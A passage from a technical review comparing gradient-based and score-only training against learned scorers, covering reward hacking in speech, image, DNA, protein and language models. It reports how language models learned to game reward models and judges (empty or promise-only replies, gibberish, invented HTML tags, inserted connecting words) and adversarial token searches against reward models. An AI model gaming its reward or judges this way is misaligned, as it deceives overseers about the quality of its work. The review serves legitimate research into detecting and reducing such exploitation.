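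For each recording, adversarial training uses the classifier's gradient to compute the small change to the classifier's internal representation that would raise the loss fastest. The classifier then learns to recognize the emotion despite that change.

With this scorer, naturalness rose to 3.81, which is 0.20 above ordinary DiffRO. The margin of error is about 0.16, again assuming independent ratings, so this difference is more convincing than the one between DiffRO and supervised fine-tuning. The method still had full gradient access, so gradient access alone doesn't necessarily make a synthesizer sound worse.

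It's less certain that the three techniques caused the improvements. On ESD, a collection of emotional speech, the classifier's accuracy was 64.4% for the baseline, 72.8% with label smoothing, 82.3% with mixing as well, and 81.7% with all three techniques. But on another collection, IEMOCAP, the baseline's accuracy was 66.0%, the same figure that Gao, Du and Zhang reported for the original DiffRO scorer. The baseline was therefore probably the original classifier, without fine-tuning on the 10,000 recordings. If so, the extra data could explain part of both the classifier's improvement and the improvement that listeners heard. Fine-tuning the baseline on the same recordings without the three techniques would have separated the two effects.

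Accuracy on new recordings also tests resistance to exploits indirectly, because people made those recordings without trying to raise the classifier's score. A classifier could label all of them correctly and still score clicks too highly.

### Positive film reviews

In *GRADE*, a preprint dated 30 December 2025, Nel compared backpropagation with two policy-gradient methods to train a language model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. The model received the opening of a film review and had to continue it in a positive tone. The scorer was a sentiment classifier that Nel trained on 5,000 labelled reviews, and it classified more than 90% of held-out reviews correctly.

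Each method trained for 250 steps with 16 continuations per step. On openings from 25,000 test reviews, the straight-through version of GRADE averaged a score of 0.763, REINFORCE 0.617, ordinary Gumbel-softmax 0.590 and PPO 0.510. The straight-through version's lead after an equal number of steps supports the speed claim. Its lead might be smaller at equal running time, since its run took about two hours and REINFORCE's took one.

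The policy-gradient baselines also look weak. REINFORCE's KL divergence from the original model stayed near zero, so training on 4,000 continuations had hardly changed the model. All the methods used the same learning rate, and tuning it separately for each would have made the comparison fairer. Nel reports very small p-values for the straight-through version's advantage, but computes them by treating the later steps of a training run as separate observations. The p-values therefore don't measure how much the result would vary if the whole run were repeated.

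Nel attributes the advantage to the gradients' lower standard deviation, which was 0.003, compared with 0.050 for REINFORCE. These numbers are hard to interpret without the average gradient size for each method, because halving every gradient would halve the standard deviation without making the gradients' direction more reliable.

*GRADE* did not measure exploitation. It used new reviews for testing but scored the continuations with the same classifier as in training, so any sentence that the classifier overrates would also count as a success in the final result. It included no second classifier, human rating or check on fluency. A convincing favourable review and a string of compliments could both score well. The generalization that Nel reports is the ability to raise the same classifier's score on new openings.

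Taken at face value, the reported KL divergences mean that the straight-through version did worse than REINFORCE on the penalized objective that Nel set for it. Its divergence was about 10 to 12 and the penalty strength was 0.1, which gives a penalty of about 1.1, more than its average score of 0.763. After subtracting the penalties, the straight-through version is at about −0.3 and REINFORCE at about 0.6. But Nel also describes the straight-through version's training loss as falling continuously, which is hard to reconcile with such a large penalty, so the reported divergence may be on a different scale from the one in the loss.

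The result for ordinary Gumbel-softmax differs from what the previous section would suggest. The score stayed near 0.35 during training, when the classifier received mixtures of tokens, but was 0.590 in testing, when it received real text. The classifier seems to have scored mixtures too low, whereas the scorer in the two-token example scored them too high. Errors on mixtures evidently don't always produce falsely high scores that an optimizer can exploit.

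### DNA and proteins with a second scorer

Experiments on biological sequences have stronger checks. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (Wang, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) introduced DRAKES, which uses Gumbel-softmax to backpropagate through a diffusion model that writes sequences by filling in blanks. The researchers found that truncating the backward pass worked better, as it does with image generators.

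In the DNA task, the generator writes enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes. The researchers had laboratory measurements for about 700,000 sequences of 200 letters each. They split the sequences by chromosome and trained two scorers on separate parts of the data, then used one to train the generator and the other to test it. An independent classifier predicted whether each sequence would be accessible inside the cell, as active enhancers should be.

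In the protein task, the model generates a chain of amino acids that should fold into a given shape. The scorer predicts the protein's stability, and a separate network, ESMFold, predicts its folded shape. The table also includes sequential Monte Carlo, a score-only method that generates many sequences at once and repeatedly copies the most promising ones, without changing the generator.

| Method | DNA: activity, second scorer | DNA: predicted accessible | Protein: stability, second scorer | Protein: close to target shape |
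|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.544 | 90.9% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 4.15 | 39.9% | 0.659 | 93.8% |
| DRAKES without KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 1.108 | 34.1% |
| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.5% | 1.095 | 91.8% |

Removing the KL penalty raised predicted DNA activity from 5.61 to 6.44 but reduced the share of accessible sequences from 92.5% to 82.5%. The sequences also became less natural, with the correlation between their three-letter fragments and those of highly active real enhancers falling from 0.887 to 0.307. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher activity score to over-optimization. However, most of the improvement over the original model survived the accessibility check, so even the unpenalized run did much more than exploit the scorer's errors.

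The second activity scorer did not reveal the problem. It was trained on different chromosomes, but the researchers note that different chromosomes contain many similar regions, so the two scorers probably learned some of the same errors. Image scorers that all build on CLIP may share errors in the same way. The accessibility classifier was a better check because its labels came from a different kind of measurement.

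The protein result is more dramatic. Without the penalty, median predicted stability was higher by only 0.013, but the share of proteins close to the target shape fell from 91.8% to 34.1%. Both versions backpropagated through the same scorer and ended with almost the same median score. The difference in damage therefore came from the penalty, and a developer who looked only at the median would have had no warning. (The full distributions did differ. The second scorer predicted that every unpenalized protein would be stable, against 86.4% of the penalized ones.)

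Sequential Monte Carlo is a limited comparison for gradient access. It kept protein shapes intact, but it scored lower than DRAKES on both tasks, and its sequences stay close to the original model by construction. Its results are therefore little help in predicting what a policy gradient would do when trained hard against the same scorer.

### Policy-gradient rivals of DRAKES

Several researchers have since developed ways to train the same kind of model using only scores. Zekri and Boullé (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods*, proposed SEPO. For each sampled sequence, the model estimates probability ratios between that sequence and others that differ from it by one token. SEPO adjusts the logarithms of these ratios according to the sampled sequence's score. They tested it on DNA and text. Their practical objections to DRAKES are that it needs a differentiable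 reward and that a large reward model takes up a lot of memory during the backward pass.

Ma, Nabati and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces*, train a diffusion model without using the scorer's gradient. Their method draws a batch of sequences and defines a target distribution in which each sequence's probability rises exponentially with its advantage, its value compared with the average. It then trains the model to match that distribution by minimizing either the forward or the reverse KL divergence. Minimizing the forward divergence encourages the model to keep some probability on every high-scoring sequence, while minimizing the reverse concentrates it on the best ones. The forward version learned faster at first, but the reverse version ended higher on difficult tasks. The choice could also affect exploitation,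 since a model that concentrates on the highest-scoring sequences will also concentrate on any that the scorer badly overrates.

Ma and colleagues tested on DNA sequences, among other data, and claim better sample efficiency than earlier methods. For images, backpropagating through the scorer raised scores much faster than policy gradients did. That advantage may be smaller for sequences, because the backward pass must go through many relaxed steps. Sample efficiency doesn't show which method exploits the scorer more.

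*Discrete Diffusion Trajectory Alignment via Stepwise Decomposition* (2025) compares its method with DRAKES and the policy-gradient method diffu-GRPO. It claims 12.3% higher predicted activity than DRAKES, along with natural-looking sequences. But removing the penalty from DRAKES raised its predicted activity by 15% and worsened its accessibility result, so higher predicted activity is weak evidence of better DNA. To learn whether backpropagation exploits the activity scorer more severely than a policy gradient does, a researcher would have to train DRAKES and a policy-gradient method to the same predicted activity, then compare how many of their sequences pass the accessibility check.

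## Tests that search for errors in language reward models

Training experiments can reveal only the errors that a particular generator happened to exploit. Researchers can also search directly for text that a reward model scores too highly, including text that a chatbot wouldn't write. Finding a terrible reply with a high score shows that the error exists and that the search method can reach it, but a chatbot trained on the same reward model may never learn to write such replies. A failed search is harder to interpret, because the reward model may be sound or the search may have been too weak.

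Some searches with gradient access have found very little, while some that used only scores have found gibberish that scores much higher than good answers. The range of text a search can try seems to explain these results better than whether it has gradient access.

### Gradient search on three process reward models

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution. They took eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and optimized one set of extra tokens to raise the average score of all eight. The extra tokens don't correct the mistakes, so a large increase in the score means the scorer is wrong.

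The search used Gumbel-softmax, so each position began as a mixture of tokens. An entropy penalty then pushed each mixture towards a single real token, and its weight rose from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 steps. At the final weight, if each of 100 positions had an entropy of 0.1 (roughly a 98% to 2% split between two tokens), the penalty would be one point, as large as the scorer's whole range.

The table gives the average scores. The last column shows the effect of the 100 tokens on eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which the search hadn't used.

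| Scorer | No extra tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | New problems, without and with 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 | 0.305 / 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 | 0.320 / 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 | 0.287 / 0.245 |

The small Skywork model failed badly. The winning tokens were mostly connecting words such as "therefore" and formatting marks, and they worked almost as well on the new problems. The score didn't depend on one exact pattern either. Tiwari and colleagues perturbed the tokens and found that the high-scoring region around them was 2.2 times as large as the one around random tokens. (That measure needs some caution, since the region was larger still for the Qwen model, where the attack failed.)

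They had also tried a single continuous vector, which did not have to match a real token, on the small Skywork model. They describe the rise in score as substantial but give no figure. One real token raised the score by only 0.052. The difference fits the earlier point that relaxation lets the search reach inputs that no text can produce, though a test with 100 continuous vectors would have been a better comparison.

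The results for the two larger models are weaker evidence of robustness than they look. On the larger Skywork model, optimizing 100 tokens worked slightly less well than optimizing 50. Optimizing more tokens should usually work at least as well, so the search was probably working poorly. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the model's size provides some defence, but they used only one random seed, and the same settings may have suited the smaller model better.

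The Qwen score fell from 0.658 to 0.355 with a single inserted token, even though the optimizer was trying to raise it. The insertion evidently lowered the score more than the search could raise it. Qwen's score for a solution is the lowest score of any step, and Tiwari and colleagues think that raising one step's score lowered others. A minimum also gives a gradient search little information, because the gradient comes only from the worst step. The Qwen baselines for the two sets of problems, 0.658 and 0.287, show how much an average over eight solutions can vary.

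### Training on the same scorers without gradients

Tiwari and colleagues then used two of these scorers as rewards for GRPO, which relies only on their scores. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the AIME 2024 problems. With the small Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%.

With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to reply to every problem with only a sentence stating that it would solve the problem step by step. This reply contains no wrong step, so its lowest step score is perfect.

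Score-only training with GRPO therefore found a complete exploit in the scorer on which the gradient search had failed. The gradient search could only insert tokens before a flawed solution, so the scorer could still penalize the flawed steps. GRPO could change the whole reply and even omit the mathematics.

The exploits of the small Skywork scorer also differed, with GRPO leading to elaborate but faulty reasoning instead of strings of connecting words. To see how much of the reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had another model rephrase the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. Before training, the model averaged 0.246, so they attribute 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% may not come from better mathematics, since a scorer can also overrate the content of a wrong solution.

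### Gibberish found from scores alone

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search for errors outside natural language. In their method, TOMPA, a language model writes a reply, a fixed rule replaces each token with another, and the reward model scores the resulting text. GRPO, without the usual KL penalty, then makes the original tokens more probable if their replacements scored well.

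The experiment used two replacement rules. The first took token numbers from one model's vocabulary and looked them up in another's, where the same number usually stands for something unrelated. The second applied one fixed random shuffle to a single vocabulary. Training used 10,000 real user prompts, and testing used 100 others, with eight replies to each. GPT-5 supplied one reference answer per prompt. Each table cell shows the mean score, followed by the share of replies that scored above the reference.

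| Replies | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 references | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 / 0% | −7.94 / 1% |
| TOMPA, numbers read in another vocabulary | 33.64 / 97.6% | 16.86 / 97.9% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 / 100% | 14.81 / 92.9% |

The winning replies mix fragments of several languages with repeated pieces of computer code, and no reader would mistake them for answers. The Llama-based reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models pick the best of several replies. A high rank there evidently provides little protection against errors on text unlike the benchmark's.

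The scores for random tokens show that these reward models don't overrate gibberish in general. Before training, the replies from the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, and about 1% of them scored higher than the references. GRPO raised that average by 62 points using only scores, so a policy gradient can find very specific patterns that a neural network overrates.

The patterns can also be long. When Zhang and colleagues cut the replies from the first rule to 1,792 tokens, the Llama-based model scored them at about 7, well below the references, while the full 2,048-token replies scored above 30. An inspector who read and scored only the opening of each reply would have missed the exploit.

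### What the search can change

Shuffling a vocabulary doesn't change which token sequences are possible, so an ordinary language model could in principle emit every string that TOMPA found. The shuffle changes only which strings are likely at the start of training, and therefore where policy-gradient optimization begins.

An ordinary chatbot trained to raise its score probably wouldn't reach the gibberish that scores 43.78. Random tokens and shuffled replies both score far below sensible answers, so the chatbot would first have to pass through a region of low scores. Backpropagation would face the same obstacle, because it also moves toward higher scores. TOMPA doesn't have to cross the low-scoring region because it starts on the other side.

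Score-only searches that stay within readable language find different errors. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* contrasts TOMPA with Adv-RM, the method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). Adv-RM uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write replies that the target reward model scores highly and other reward models don't. It found such replies for three leading reward models. One overrated replies that just repeated the prompt, and another overrated replies without punctuation. These replies are strange but readable, unlike TOMPA's gibberish. Both methods used scores without gradients, so gradient access can't explain the difference. It most plausibly comes from the text each method could reach, although Adv-RM's extra reward models also steered its search.

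In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. For models based on Google's Gemma 2, that meant about 256,000 tokens. This exhaustive search needs no gradient and always finds the highest-scoring token. The smallest reward model gave its top tokens, such as "LOVE", scores of about 4.6.

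They then used a modified version of GCG to find longer replies for the same reward model and question. A three-token reply, the word "LIFE" with a full stop and the asterisks that mark bold type, scored 9.4. The exhaustive search had already found the highest-scoring one-token reply, which no gradient could have improved on, so the extra 4.8 points came from allowing a longer reply.

The type claim often rests on the observation that gradient searches produce unnatural text. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) quantify this in *AdvJudge-Zero* using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a language model would be choosing among at each position. Their gradient-free search found strings with perplexities between 1 and 100, and they give a range of 1 million to 100 million for gradient-based attacks.

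But their search considers only continuations to which a language model already assigns high probability, so the text it finds has low perplexity by design. GCG can pick any token in the vocabulary, and its objective does not favor fluent ones. TOMPA shows that a method without gradients also produces gibberish when it isn't restricted to ordinary language. The gibberish in gradient searches therefore probably comes mainly from this freedom, and a gradient search confined to likely tokens would probably find more natural exploits.

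### Why this is not a controlled comparison

*Reward Under Attack* and TOMPA together suggest that the search space can matter more than gradient access, but the two studies differ in almost everything else, including the scale of their scores. *Reward Under Attack* attacked scorers of mathematical steps, using gradients to search for a single set of at most 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to every problem. TOMPA attacked scorers of whole chatbot replies by training a language model to write up to 2,048 tokens for each prompt, and these outputs had to score higher than good answers.

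The scoring budgets also differ greatly. If the gradient search scored all eight solutions at each of its 1,000 steps, it used 8,000 scores, each with a backward pass. A single pass through TOMPA's training prompts takes 80,000 scores.

The contrast on the Qwen process reward model is better evidence, because both optimizers were run against the same scorer. But they were allowed to change different parts of the reply, and Tiwari and colleagues didn't give them equal budgets. A gradient search that could rewrite the entire solution might have found the empty promise too.

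No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to run a gradient search and a score-only search on the same language reward model, over the same text and with the same budget. Cardoso and colleagues used a similar design to compare GCG with BEAST, but their targets were features inside a language model.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) also makes a partly matched comparison without a reward model. It compares GCG with random search, giving each method ten extra tokens. GCG tests 128 single-token swaps per round and makes the best one. The random search redraws all ten tokens each round, so it can't build on a good partial result. If GCG did better, the reason could be the gradient or the gradual improvement. A better control would keep GCG's procedure but draw the 128 swaps at random.

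### Which errors training adopts

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) calculated in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how far a chatbot would have to diverge from its original behavior to adopt an exploit found by gradient search. They used a faster variant of GCG to search for strings that the reward model Starling 7B scores highly. The chatbot Llama 2 would produce their best string about once in 10⁵⁸² replies. If it produced that string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved as before, its KL divergence from the original model would be about 13.35, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. With the same KL divergence, it could instead always give replies from the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of its original ones. Training with a KL penalty would therefore not favor such a string.

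Li and colleagues compared the errors found by search with those that models learned to exploit during training. They studied judges, which are language models that read a question, a reply and the correct answer, then output "Yes" or "No". Developers can use this verdict as a reward. The search found short strings that changed a judge's verdict from "No" to "Yes".

Replacing the whole reply with a string changed the verdict on more than 90% of wrong answers for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. But an answer counted if any string in the collection worked, and one collection had 936 strings. When Li and colleagues instead added the strings to the end of a wrong solution, the average success rate was 58% for Omni-Judge, 27.5% for a small Llama judge, and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges.

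They then trained a language model with 500 million parameters by GRPO, without showing it any of the strings. A Qwen judge with 30 billion parameters provided the reward. In five of ten runs on one set of mathematics problems, and three of ten on another, the judge approved at least 200 wrong outputs. Across all 20 runs, it approved wrong outputs 13,190 times, and 88% of these approvals were for empty replies.

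The search had tried strings of one to seven tokens, so it never tested an empty reply. Only about 2% of the outputs, a little over 230, contained the fragments of chat formatting that the search had found, so Li and colleagues' claim that training converged on the errors from their search is true of only a small part of the outputs.

For two other judges, the search results were a poor guide to what happened in training. Strings found on other models fooled Omni-Judge on more than 96% of wrong answers in three of four datasets, yet GRPO training against it didn't collapse, because the small language model never produced the formatting strings that fooled the judge. The same collection fooled general-verifier less than 4% of the time, but training against it collapsed in all five runs. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, general-verifier tended to supply one and mark it correct.

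A larger language model might have found Omni-Judge's weakness, and a search aimed at general-verifier might have found more. In a separate check, strings that imitate chat formatting fooled general-verifier on 32% of wrong answers in one dataset. Even so, a developer who picked the judge with the better search results would have picked the one that failed in training.

Testing individual strings also can't show how learning to exploit an error affects the rest of a model's behaviour. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to exploit a frozen reward model on coding tasks. The language model also became more sycophantic, although its training hadn't directly rewarded sycophancy.

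## Interventions that reduce exploitation and what they reveal about its cause

Developers have tried many ways to keep a generator from exploiting its scorer, and the results are also evidence about what causes the exploitation. If gradient access is the cause, removing the scorer's gradient or making it less precise should help more than limiting how far the generator moves. If the cause is heavy optimization against an imperfect scorer, better scorers and limits on movement should help whether or not the optimizer uses gradients. Most researchers tested a remedy on only one kind of optimizer, so this comparison has to combine results from different studies.

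### Limiting how far the generator moves

Clark and colleagues tried early stopping, a KL penalty and LoRA scaling as limits on DRaFT-LV. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains an added matrix BA, so after training a developer can scale the addition by replacing W₀ + BA with W₀ + αBA. Lowering α from 1 to 0 changes the pictures smoothly from the fine-tuned style back to the original one.

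In the earlier test, which trained on HPSv2 and tested on PickScore, LoRA scaling beat both the KL penalty and early stopping. Tuning it also takes less compute than tuning the KL penalty, because one training run covers every value of α, while each penalty strength needs a separate run.

All three limits left gradient access intact during training, so a developer can reduce overfitting to one scorer and still use its gradient. The KL penalty may have done worse partly because it covered only the last step and could miss changes at the earlier steps, which determine most of a picture's content. PickScore is also a lenient test because, like HPSv2, it builds on CLIP. LoRA scaling would be just as easy to apply after policy-gradient training, but nobody seems to have compared its effects after the two kinds of training.

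### Penalizing only the doubtful images

A KL penalty on every image also discourages real improvements. GARDO, a method from He et al., applies the penalty only where the score looks untrustworthy. It takes the share of the batch that an image beats on the training score and subtracts the average share the image beats on two other scorers, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For example, an image that beats 90% of the batch on text accuracy (the training score) but only 20% and 30% on the other two gets 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. Only the roughly 10% of images with the highest values receive the penalty.

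GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model, from which the penalty measures distance, with a copy of the current generator. It gives more weight to above-average images that look unlike the others in their group.

The results are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained with GRPO for 600 steps on text accuracy or 2,000 steps on GenEval. Each cell lists the training score, HPSv3 and variety, in that order. The first two training runs omit the division by the group's standard deviation, which causes separate damage.

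| Training | Text accuracy run | GenEval run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 / 9.70 / 21.84 | 0.63 / 9.70 / 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.92 / 8.32 / 19.37 | 0.94 / 6.91 / 15.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 / 9.89 / 21.32 | 0.81 / 10.17 / 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety weighting | 0.91 / 9.22 / 19.89 | 0.95 / 8.61 / 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.92 / 9.75 / 21.60 | 0.95 / 9.27 / 24.95 |

GARDO reached almost the same training scores as the runs without a penalty and kept much higher HPSv3 scores, so it did more than delay the damage. The GenEval run still lost some quality, with HPSv3 ending below the original model's 9.70. The ordinary KL penalty gave the best HPSv3 scores but lower training scores, and those runs might have lost quality if they had continued to training scores of 0.92 or 0.95.

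A separate counting experiment shows that a uniform penalty can reduce accuracy on prompts outside the training range. He and colleagues trained generators on prompts for one to nine objects and tested them on prompts for ten. Accuracy was 28% with no penalty, 9% with a uniform KL penalty of strength 0.04, and 38% with GARDO.

GRPO never uses the scorer's gradient, so the damage that GARDO prevented can't have come from gradient access. GARDO relies on extra information about which scores to distrust. Adding the two other scorers to the reward, each with a weight of 0.1, was less effective and considerably slowed the rise in text accuracy.

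### Making the scorer noisier or harder to fool

Dropout is the most direct attempt to weaken the gradient, but the generator trained by Clark and colleagues still lost variety, even at a dropout rate of 0.95.

The scorer was the aesthetic predictor, and its linear use of CLIP's features helps explain this. With standard dropout at a rate of 0.95, each feature survives one time in 20 and counts 20 times as much when it does. A feature that normally adds *a* to the score therefore still adds *a* on average, but with a variance of 19*a*². If the dropout acted on these features, the generator received a much noisier gradient with the same mean. Collapse under those conditions suggests that it doesn't require a precise gradient, which fits the proof by Jena and colleagues. The experiment is weaker evidence about exploits of the scorer's errors, which could depend more on precision.

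Clark and colleagues also added a reward for differences between pictures in the same batch, measured by either Euclidean distance or LPIPS. Neither measure worked well. A large weight on LPIPS increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and led to overly stylized pictures. LPIPS is itself a learned network, so a generator may be able to raise the LPIPS score in ways that people wouldn't value as variety.

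Using an ensemble of scorers changes the score being optimized. Suppose three scorers give a good reply 7 points each and give an exploit 5, 5 and 14. The exploit has the higher average (8 against 7), but the good reply has the higher minimum (7 against 5). *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested taking the minimum, and another rule that subtracts points for disagreement, on language models. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. With best-of-n sampling, neither rule led to over-optimization, while plain averaging did when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Under PPO, both rules reduced over-optimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

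Both optimizers in that experiment used only scores, but ensembles can also help when the optimizer has gradient access. Averaging five scorers improved gradient ascent on two of the robot design tasks. An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three small output layers on one shared network did about as well under PPO as three complete reward models. Training separate models on the same data may therefore do little to make their errors more independent.

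For image generators, *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) found that over-optimization was especially noticeable with scorers whose scores matched human judgments poorly. Its remedy, TextNorm, adjusts each score according to how confidently the scorer matches the image to its own prompt rather than to similar prompts with different meanings. When people compared how well images matched their prompts, models trained on the adjusted scores won twice as often as models trained on the unadjusted ones.

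Better scorers have also reduced damage when the optimizer kept gradient access, as with RRPO's hardened emotion classifier and the conservative scorers for robot design.

### Putting a surrogate between generator and scorer

Backpropagating through a surrogate, a model trained to imitate the scorer, is a more specific test of gradient access because the generator never receives the real scorer's gradient.

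In *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried this on a fast generator that learns to imitate Stable Diffusion 2.1 in two to four steps. During training, the generator turns a noisy picture into a clean one with a single network call, and the scorer rates the result. When they backpropagated through ImageReward, the pictures filled with high-frequency noise. The backward pass covered the whole call, and training used pictures at many noise levels, so this damage can occur even when the gradient isn't limited to the last denoising steps.

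The noise disappeared when the generator trained against a surrogate that works on the compressed image. At each training iteration, the surrogate learns to reproduce ImageReward's preferences among a real image and two generated ones, while the generator learns to raise the surrogate's score.

The table gives results for images generated in four steps. HPSv2.1 is a newer version of HPSv2, and its scores here are averaged over four styles and multiplied by 100. FID measures distance from real images.

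| Scorer used in training | HPSv2.1, direct gradient | HPSv2.1, surrogate | FID, direct gradient | FID, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 31.7 | 26.9 | 42.69 | 17.20 |
| HPSv2.1 | 34.0 | 28.2 | 25.11 | 17.52 |
| PickScore | 29.1 | 24.0 | 22.02 | 16.27 |

Without any scorer, the fast generator had an HPSv2.1 score of 20.2 and an FID of 19.05.

With ImageReward, replacing the real scorer's gradient with a surrogate removed the noise, but this doesn't establish that gradient access caused it, because the surrogate also seems to have weakened the optimization. It lowered HPSv2.1 by about five points with all three scorers. Training directly on CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its text, gave an HPSv2.1 score of 27.5 and an FID of 19.22. These are close to the ImageReward surrogate's 26.9 and 17.20, even though the generator followed the scorer's own gradient.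 A fairer test would compare the surrogate's pictures with those from an early checkpoint of the direct ImageReward run, at the same ImageReward score.

The noise also seems to be specific to ImageReward. Li and colleagues greatly increased the weight on each of the other three scorers, still backpropagating through them directly, and the noise didn't appear. HPSv2.1 led to repeated objects and saturated colours, PickScore to muted colours, and CLIPScore to pictures with the words of the prompt written into them. Those words resemble the numbers that DDPO's policy gradient learned to draw for LLaVA, and they are strong evidence that direct gradients can find more than fine textures.

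HPSv2.1 gave the noisy pictures high scores. Li and colleagues suspect this is because it shrinks images before rating them, which hides fine noise. The other three scorers also shrink images, so shrinking alone can't explain why only ImageReward produced the noise.

Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, use a similar surrogate to supply gradients for scorers that have none. They justify their method, LaSRO, by efficiency and stability rather than by the removal of high-frequency artifacts. Policy gradients are hard to apply to two-step generators because the second step adds no noise and so has no probability to adjust, and because a small change in the half-finished picture can change the result sharply. LaSRO improved picture quality where variants of DDPO and Diffusion-DPO, a method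 that trains on preferences, were unstable or inefficient. Adding a gradient helped here, although the comparison doesn't measure exploitation at equal scores.

Uehara and colleagues point out that a developer who already has accurate but non-differentiable feedback must collect data and build a differentiable surrogate just to use backpropagation.

### Regularizing the policy's own gradient

Gradient regularization has a misleading name in this context, because it doesn't restrict access to the scorer's gradient. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply it to language models trained with a variant of GRPO, which sees only scores. If J(φ) is the average score of a model with weights φ, training maximizes

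J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient in this formula is the policy gradient.

The penalty favours broad peaks in the average score over sharp ones. Near a peak of the form −(a/2)d², where d is the distance from the top, the slope is −ad. At d = 0.1, the squared slope is 0.01 for a broad peak with a = 1 and 1 for a sharp peak with a = 10. Noisy training updates keep moving the model around near the top, so the penalty is larger around a sharp peak.

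Ackermann and colleagues argue that scores are more accurate on broad peaks. If the true reward changes gradually between similar replies, a scorer that gives two nearly identical replies very different scores must be wrong about at least one of them. They prove that the scorer's loss on preference pairs exceeds the best possible loss by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(k))²P

Here σ is the logistic function, P is the share of reply pairs that are close together but differ in score by more than K, and k is the most that the true rewards of such a pair can differ. With K = 3, k = 0.1 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.037. The full argument assumes continuous outputs with Gaussian noise, and it isn't clear how to measure the distance between two pieces of text, so the support for language models is mainly experimental.

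In practice, the training program computes the policy gradient, takes a small trial step along it and computes the gradient again from the same replies. The difference between the two gradients shows how to reduce the penalty. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating replies.

The table compares the method against a KL penalty on Qwen 2.5 models. The first column gives the share of replies that a judge preferred to reference replies, after training on a reward model. The other columns give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For those columns, the reward came from either a small language model acting as judge or a rule that checks the answer and its format.

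| Training | Preferred replies, 3B | Judge reward, 0.5B | Judge reward, 1.5B | Rule reward, 0.5B | Rule reward, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The judge was given the correct answer and scored responses from 1 to 5. Without regularization, the language models learned to confuse it by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. In the 0.5B runs, the policy gradient grew as this behavior began. With the rule, which is harder to exploit, the KL penalty reduced accuracy while gradient regularization raised it.

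The results for preferred replies are less impressive than the 3B column suggests, because the lead over the KL penalty was 1.6 percentage points for the two smaller models. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the replies, so the test can't detect errors in that model's preferences.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favour a broad peak where the scorer is wrong, though they didn't see this happen. One possible example is the process reward model that gave a perfect score to replies that only promised to solve the problem step by step. Once a language model makes that promise every time, all its replies get the same score, so the policy gradient is zero and the penalty has no effect.

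These experiments are relevant to the type claim because a policy gradient found sharp, narrow exploits without the scorer's gradient. "Sharp" here refers to changes in the language model's weights, so the exploits aren't necessarily as fragile as an exact pixel pattern. Direct backpropagation also estimates ∇J, so a developer could add the same penalty to DRaFT and test whether it removes texture exploits.

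### Where the remedies point

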